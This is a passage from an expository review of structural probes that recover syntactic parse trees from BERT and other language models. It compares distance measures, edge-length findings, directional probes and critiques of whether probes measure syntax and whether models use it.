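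The impossibility proof alone doesn't explain why plain distance did worse on BERT. If BERT's steps are already close to perpendicular, then words 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges apart are at plain distances of about 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, and no change of scale turns those into 1, 2, 3 and 4. But this explanation assumes the perpendicular arrangement, which itself needs explaining. The theorem shows that a network could store trees tidily this way, but not that training should lead it to do so.

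Training a probe to put distances in the right order, whatever their size, avoids the choice between plain and squared distance, because squaring doesn't change the order. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) did this for part of the training in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They gave language models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, spatial layouts and other networks of relations, and compared distances between the models' vectors with distances in the network described. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rank correlation reached about 0.80, against roughly zero for the same model with random weights, so the distance code isn't limited to syntax or to trees.

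### Other ways to measure the distance

Like squared Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) fits every tree exactly. In the recipe for Theorem 1, two positions differ by 0, 1 or −1 in each coordinate, so the absolute values and the squares have the same sum. Kádár and colleagues proved that a rotation can turn any Pythagorean embedding into an exact Manhattan embedding. The reverse isn't true, and Manhattan distance needs far fewer dimensions, only half the number of leaves (nodes with only one edge), rounded up. If "out", "of" and "food" follow "was" in a chain, the chef sentence has four leaves and fits in 2 dimensions instead of 10.

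They used both distances to build parsers. Unlike a probe, their network learned its own word vectors, and it predicted each word's parent using only the distances between them. When they trained it only to match tree distances in English, it found the right parent for 90.28% of words with squared distance and 90.53% with Manhattan distance. Manhattan distance was also more accurate with each of the three other training objectives they tried, once by five points. Their best Manhattan version averaged 90.18% over 16 languages, compared with 90.45% for a standard parser without the geometric constraint. A parser can evidently use an explicit geometric tree and lose little accuracy. But squared distance has no advantage when a network is free to learn either geometry, so the mathematics alone isn't enough reason to prefer it.

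White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, criticized Reif and her coauthors for interpreting the geometry without considering the rest of BERT's architecture. They replaced the probe's distance with one based on a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity that falls off quickly as two points move apart:

$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2-2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|Bh_i-Bh_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

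The matrix $B$ is the same size as before, so the new probe has no more parameters than the old one. They tested both on a multilingual version of BERT:

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
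| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe recovered more edges than the linear probe in all six languages, but its correlation with the full set of tree distances fell in three of them. This is because its squared distance can never exceed 2, so it can separate neighbours from other words but has little range left to distinguish a tree distance of 5 from one of 9. White and colleagues' formulas define the linear probe with plain rather than squared distance. If their code did the same, part of the gain may come from comparing the RBF probe with the weaker version of the linear probe.

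They attribute the gain to the kernel's resemblance to attention. BERT computes its attention weights from the exponential of a dot product of two vectors, which is almost the same function as the exponential above if the vectors all have the same length. For points close together, the RBF formula reduces to squared Euclidean distance divided by $\sigma^2$, so another possible reason squared distance works well is that it approximates something attention can use. The resemblance is loose, however, because attention applies a different matrix to each of the two words while the probe applies the same matrix to both, and the vectors need not have equal length.

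A third proposal replaces Euclidean space with hyperbolic space, which is curved so that the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of nodes in a branching tree does with depth. Reif and her coauthors had suggested Pythagorean embeddings as a simpler alternative. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) compared the two on the Penn Treebank in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*. On layer 16 of BERT-large, a 64-dimensional hyperbolic probe raised UUAS from 81.7 to 85.9 and the correlation with tree distance from 0.87 to 0.90. The gains were larger for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words.

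On ELMo's context-free vectors, the hyperbolic probe scored 25.8, slightly below the Euclidean probe's 26.8, which suggests that its extra flexibility had not let it learn to parse on its own. Its advantage disappeared as Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature to zero, so the advantage seems to depend on the curved space. They still declined to conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic, because the probe itself introduces the curvature before measuring distances. They also followed Hewitt and Manning in training the probe to match *squared* distance, although Theorem 1 gives no reason to square distances in a curved space.

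## How BERT's trees differ from the ideal

In a Pythagorean embedding, every edge of the parse tree has length 1 and is perpendicular to every other edge. Hewitt and Manning's probe misses almost a fifth of the edges in BERT-large, so BERT's trees can't have exactly this shape. Reif and colleagues drew some of the trees to see where they deviate from it, and then measured their edges.

### Drawing the trees

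Reif and coauthors took sentences from the Penn Treebank, extracted the context embeddings from layer 16 of BERT-large and multiplied them by Hewitt and Manning's matrix. This gave each word a point with 1,024 coordinates. They drew the points in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the perpendicular directions in which the points are most spread out. They joined grammatically linked words with lines, coloured by how much each pair's distance differed from the value expected from the tree. Dotted lines joined words that had no grammatical link but were much closer than expected.

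For the sentence "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", Reif and coauthors compared BERT's tree with an exact Pythagorean embedding, a random branch embedding and a control that placed every word at random. BERT's tree clearly resembled the exact and random branch embeddings.

This resemblance is weak evidence, because Hewitt and Manning had trained the matrix to produce tree-like distances on the same treebank. The example is also easy, because under the usual dependency rules its eight words form an unbranched chain, which even plain distance can fit. Chains also suit a flat picture. Two dimensions capture about 79% of the variance in an exact embedding of an eight-word chain, but only 33% if one word has the other seven as its children.

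In BERT's trees, prepositions tended to be too close to the words they relate to, as with "sale" and "of" or "same" and "as". Linked pairs of nouns tended to be too far apart.

### Edge lengths

Reif and her coauthors then averaged the edge lengths for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5, compared with an ideal of 1. Verb particles such as "up" (prt) and adverbial clauses (advcl) had the shortest edges. The longest edges were for fixed expressions such as "because of" (mwe), clauses placed side by side (parataxis), and passive auxiliaries (auxpass), such as "was" in "was sold".

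The chart's caption calls these numbers squared lengths, while the paper's text calls them distances. Squared lengths are more plausible, since the probe's training pushes the squared length of every edge towards 1. The plain lengths would then run from about 1.1 to 1.6. If 2.5 were a plain length, its square would be 6.25, and "was" and "sold" would typically be about as far apart as words separated by six edges.

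Reif and her coauthors suggested two explanations for the variation. It might come from something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence. Or BERT might represent a weighted tree, in which some grammatical links count as longer than others.

### Linear distance or a weighted tree?

Linear distance is easy to check against figures that Vigneaux and colleagues published for the same treebank. The table covers the five relations at the extremes. A relation's span is the linear distance that 90% of its links don't exceed, so a span of 1 means that at least 90% of the links join neighbouring words.

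| Relation | Average edge length | Span | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle (prt) | about 1.2 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Adverbial clause (advcl) | about 1.2 | 17 | 0.8% |
| Fixed expression (mwe) | about 2.5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Passive auxiliary (auxpass) | about 2.5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Parataxis | about 2.5 | 17 | 0.2% |

Linear distance between words explains the edge lengths only for particles and parataxis. Adverbial clauses have short edges despite spanning up to 17 positions, and fixed expressions have long edges although their words are adjacent. All five relations are also rare, so getting their lengths wrong adds little to the probe's training error. Some of the extreme values may therefore reflect how the probe was trained more than how BERT represents syntax.

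Linear distance matters a great deal for whether the probe finds an edge at all. Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the share of edges that a probe on BERT-base recovered for each of 42 relations, then used a regression to predict that share. Three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variance: the mean of its log linear distance, the spread of its log linear distance, and the diversity of its head words (the words that others depend on). Their measure of diversity counts words with similar meanings as nearly the same word. Doubling a relation's typical linear distance lowered the predicted recovery by about 17 percentage points. Greater diversity among the head words also lowered it, while diversity among the dependents had no comparable effect.

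The distance between words affects the probe's accuracy much more for some relations than for others. Clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies", span as many positions as adverbial clauses, but the probe's accuracy on them hardly falls with distance.

Some relations with long edges were recovered better than others with short ones. Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries had some of the longest edges in BERT-large but were among the relations that the BERT-base probe recovered best. Adverbial clauses had some of the shortest edges, but the probe recovered them worst. This is possible because the minimum spanning tree depends on relative distances. "Because" can be far from "of" and still connect to it if it is even farther from every other word. The verbs of a main clause and an adverbial clause can be close together and still not be joined by an edge if a series of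 shorter steps through other words connects them. The two studies used different models and probes of different sizes, so part of the mismatch may disappear if both quantities are measured in one model.

The preference for nearby words may come from the probe as much as from the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues pointed out that most links in the training data are between neighbouring words, which could bias any probe trained on them. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", their probes tended to connect "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The probes also did badly on deeply nested structure. They did much better than the models' raw distances overall, but no better for links ten levels down the tree.

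Average edge lengths aren't enough to show whether BERT has a weighted tree, because the weights would also have to add up along longer paths. A test would have to include pairs of words several edges apart.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, provide evidence that edge lengths carry grammatical information, though not in the form of one weight per relation. They compared questions such as these:

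- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three question types, one subject edge links the pronoun to the final verb. In all 13 models they tested, this edge was longer in the "expect" type than in the "see" type at most layers, and shorter in the "think" type. The differences in squared distance were typically 0.1 to 0.3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer edge, but linear distance can't explain the shorter one, because the pronoun and verb are next to each other in both the "see" and "think" questions.

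Chen and Chin interpret this through minimalist syntax, a theory associated with Noam Chomsky in which the grammar builds sentences in stages called phases. In their analysis, "he" and "ate" are closer together because they share a phase that "him" and "eat" lack. A simpler explanation may be that a subject pronoun goes with a verb in the past tense.

To rule this out, Chen and Chin left the sentence itself alone and changed only the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". They predicted that this would bring the pronoun and the final verb closer together and move "what" away from the pronoun, and that the opposite swap would do the reverse. The 13 models they tested did not include BERT, and all four predictions held in 8 of them. The main verb therefore affects the geometry of the clause after it, but the phase explanation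 has exceptions, and Chen and Chin present it as only one possible account.

### Do edges have directions?

The structural probe uses only the lengths of edges, not their directions. If BERT used the same direction for every edge between a verb and its subject, its vectors would also encode the tree's grammatical labels.

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, looked for such directions in a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They fitted structural probes without relation labels. For each pair of linked words, they subtracted the dependent's mapped vector from the head's and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences formed clusters that largely matched the standard grammatical relations, and the same relation in different languages usually fell into the same cluster.

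Word order may partly explain the mismatches. Adjectives before a noun formed a separate cluster from adjectives after it, and phrases such as "in the morning" clustered with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects when they came elsewhere. This part of the study was qualitative, and the plotting method, t-SNE, can distort the separation between clusters. But the clusters were much less coherent in a copy of the model with random weights.

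Diego-Simón put numbers on the idea with the Polar Probe, a single matrix trained on two goals at once. Squared distances have to match the tree, as before. In addition, edges of the same type should point in the same direction, and edges of different types should be perpendicular. One test measured how often two edges of the same type had more similar directions than two edges of different types:

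| Vectors | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Raw vectors, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50 |

Chance would give a score of 50. The structural probe's directions are informative, but less so than the raw vectors' directions, perhaps because words of the same part of speech cluster in the raw space. The Polar Probe has to learn from labelled examples, so its 95% result shows that a linear map can extract consistent directions. It does not show that the structural probe's space already contains them. On BERT-large, the Polar Probe recovered 70.2% of edges with the correct label and direction of dependence.

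Wattenberg and Viégas, who had helped write the BERT paper, discuss the possibility that networks store relations as differences between word vectors in their survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). They suggested that if "adjective modifies noun" has its own direction, removing that direction might leave an adjective and its noun with nearly the same vector, which could work as a tag showing that the two words belong together.

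Taken literally, one fixed vector per relation is incompatible with the ideal tree. In "small red house", both adjectives depend on "house". If both edges were the same vector, "small" and "red" would be at the same point, although they are two edges apart and their squared distance should be 2. For two edges $e_1$ and $e_2$ of length 1, starting from the same word,

$$\|e_1-e_2\|^2 = 2-2c,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The ideal tree needs $c=0$, and one vector per relation needs $c=1$.

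The conflict also affects words with different heads. In "The cat chased the mouse", the two determiners are four edges apart. If the cosine between their edges is $c$ and all other pairs of edges are perpendicular, the squared distance between the determiners is $4-2c$. If the determiner edges were identical, it would be only 2, the same as between "cat" and "mouse".

A compromise is possible if each edge has one part shared with other edges of its type and another part of its own. At $c=0.5$, the squared distances above would be 1 instead of 2 and 3 instead of 4. Above that value, "small" and "red" would be closer to each other than to "house", and the spanning tree would start to include wrong edges. The determiners would cause no such error, because even at $c=1$ they are farther from each other than from their nouns. This may be why the Polar Probe matched the structural probe's UUAS,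 although its two goals conflict. The compromise would mostly distort distances between words that aren't directly linked, which UUAS doesn't measure.

### Is the structural probe a good instrument?

All these measurements depend on the structural probe, and a different training objective can recover more edges from the same vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the probe with a simple parser that used a matrix of the same size. The parser is trained only to make the total length of the true tree as small as that of the minimum spanning tree, while the probe is trained to match every distance. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser's UUAS was 11.1 points higher than the probe's in English, and it scored higher in seven of nine languages. But the probe's distances correlated better with the true tree distances in all nine.

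Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively preferred UUAS, since parsing researchers understand it well and no one had given a good reason to prefer the correlation. Chi and colleagues, who included both inventors of the structural probe, replied that a perfect UUAS requires only that linked words be near each other and all other words far apart, so words two edges apart and words five edges apart could be equally distant. The parser is better for finding out how much of the tree one can recover from BERT. The correlation is more relevant to Reif and colleagues' question, which concerns the shape of the whole tree.

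The probe may also rely on meaning. Anyone who knows the words in "The chef chopped the onions" can guess which noun is the subject without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These sentences kept the original grammar, including endings such as the plural "-s".

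They compared the structural probe with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a plain left-to-right chain. The parser from the earlier paper lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across three models, though with BERT it still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors by 20.4 points.

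These drops don't show how much syntax BERT has learned, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about that. The probes' training data contained no invented words. BERT also splits most such words into unfamiliar fragments, which could make parsing harder even for a model with a purely grammatical tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of real words made little difference to the probes' accuracy, and suggested that probes might therefore work on nonsense. But an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, so their result doesn't rule out either problem.

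Reif and colleagues conjectured that BERT keeps syntax and word sense in separate subspaces. Their evidence was that the singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches space in different directions) fell faster for the product of their word-sense probe and the syntax probe than for either probe alone. This is weak evidence, because multiplying a probe by its own transpose squares its singular values and so also makes them fall faster, even though the two subspaces are identical.

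### Does the model use the tree?

As with the attention heads, finding the tree doesn't show that the model uses it. Chi and colleagues said their methods couldn't support a causal claim, and in 2026 Vigneaux and colleagues still considered it unproven that models use the encoding structural probes detect. Chen and Chin intervened by replacing the main verb's vector, but they measured the effect on other internal vectors and left open whether the model's behaviour depends on the same structure. They also cite a 2025 study of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a structural probe's accuracy didn't predict how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

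In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) followed BERT's tree through the layers and saw small phrases such as "the brilliant architect" take shape first, followed by the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. They then tested subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where a singular noun comes between the plural subject and its verb. The main verb's links appeared at different layers in the sentences BERT got right and those it got wrong, so when the links form may be related to whether BERT gets agreement right. However, BERT-base got 984 of 1,000 sentences right, so for that model the comparison rests on 16 errors. It is also only a correlation, because they didn't change the tree to see whether BERT's choice of verb changed with it.
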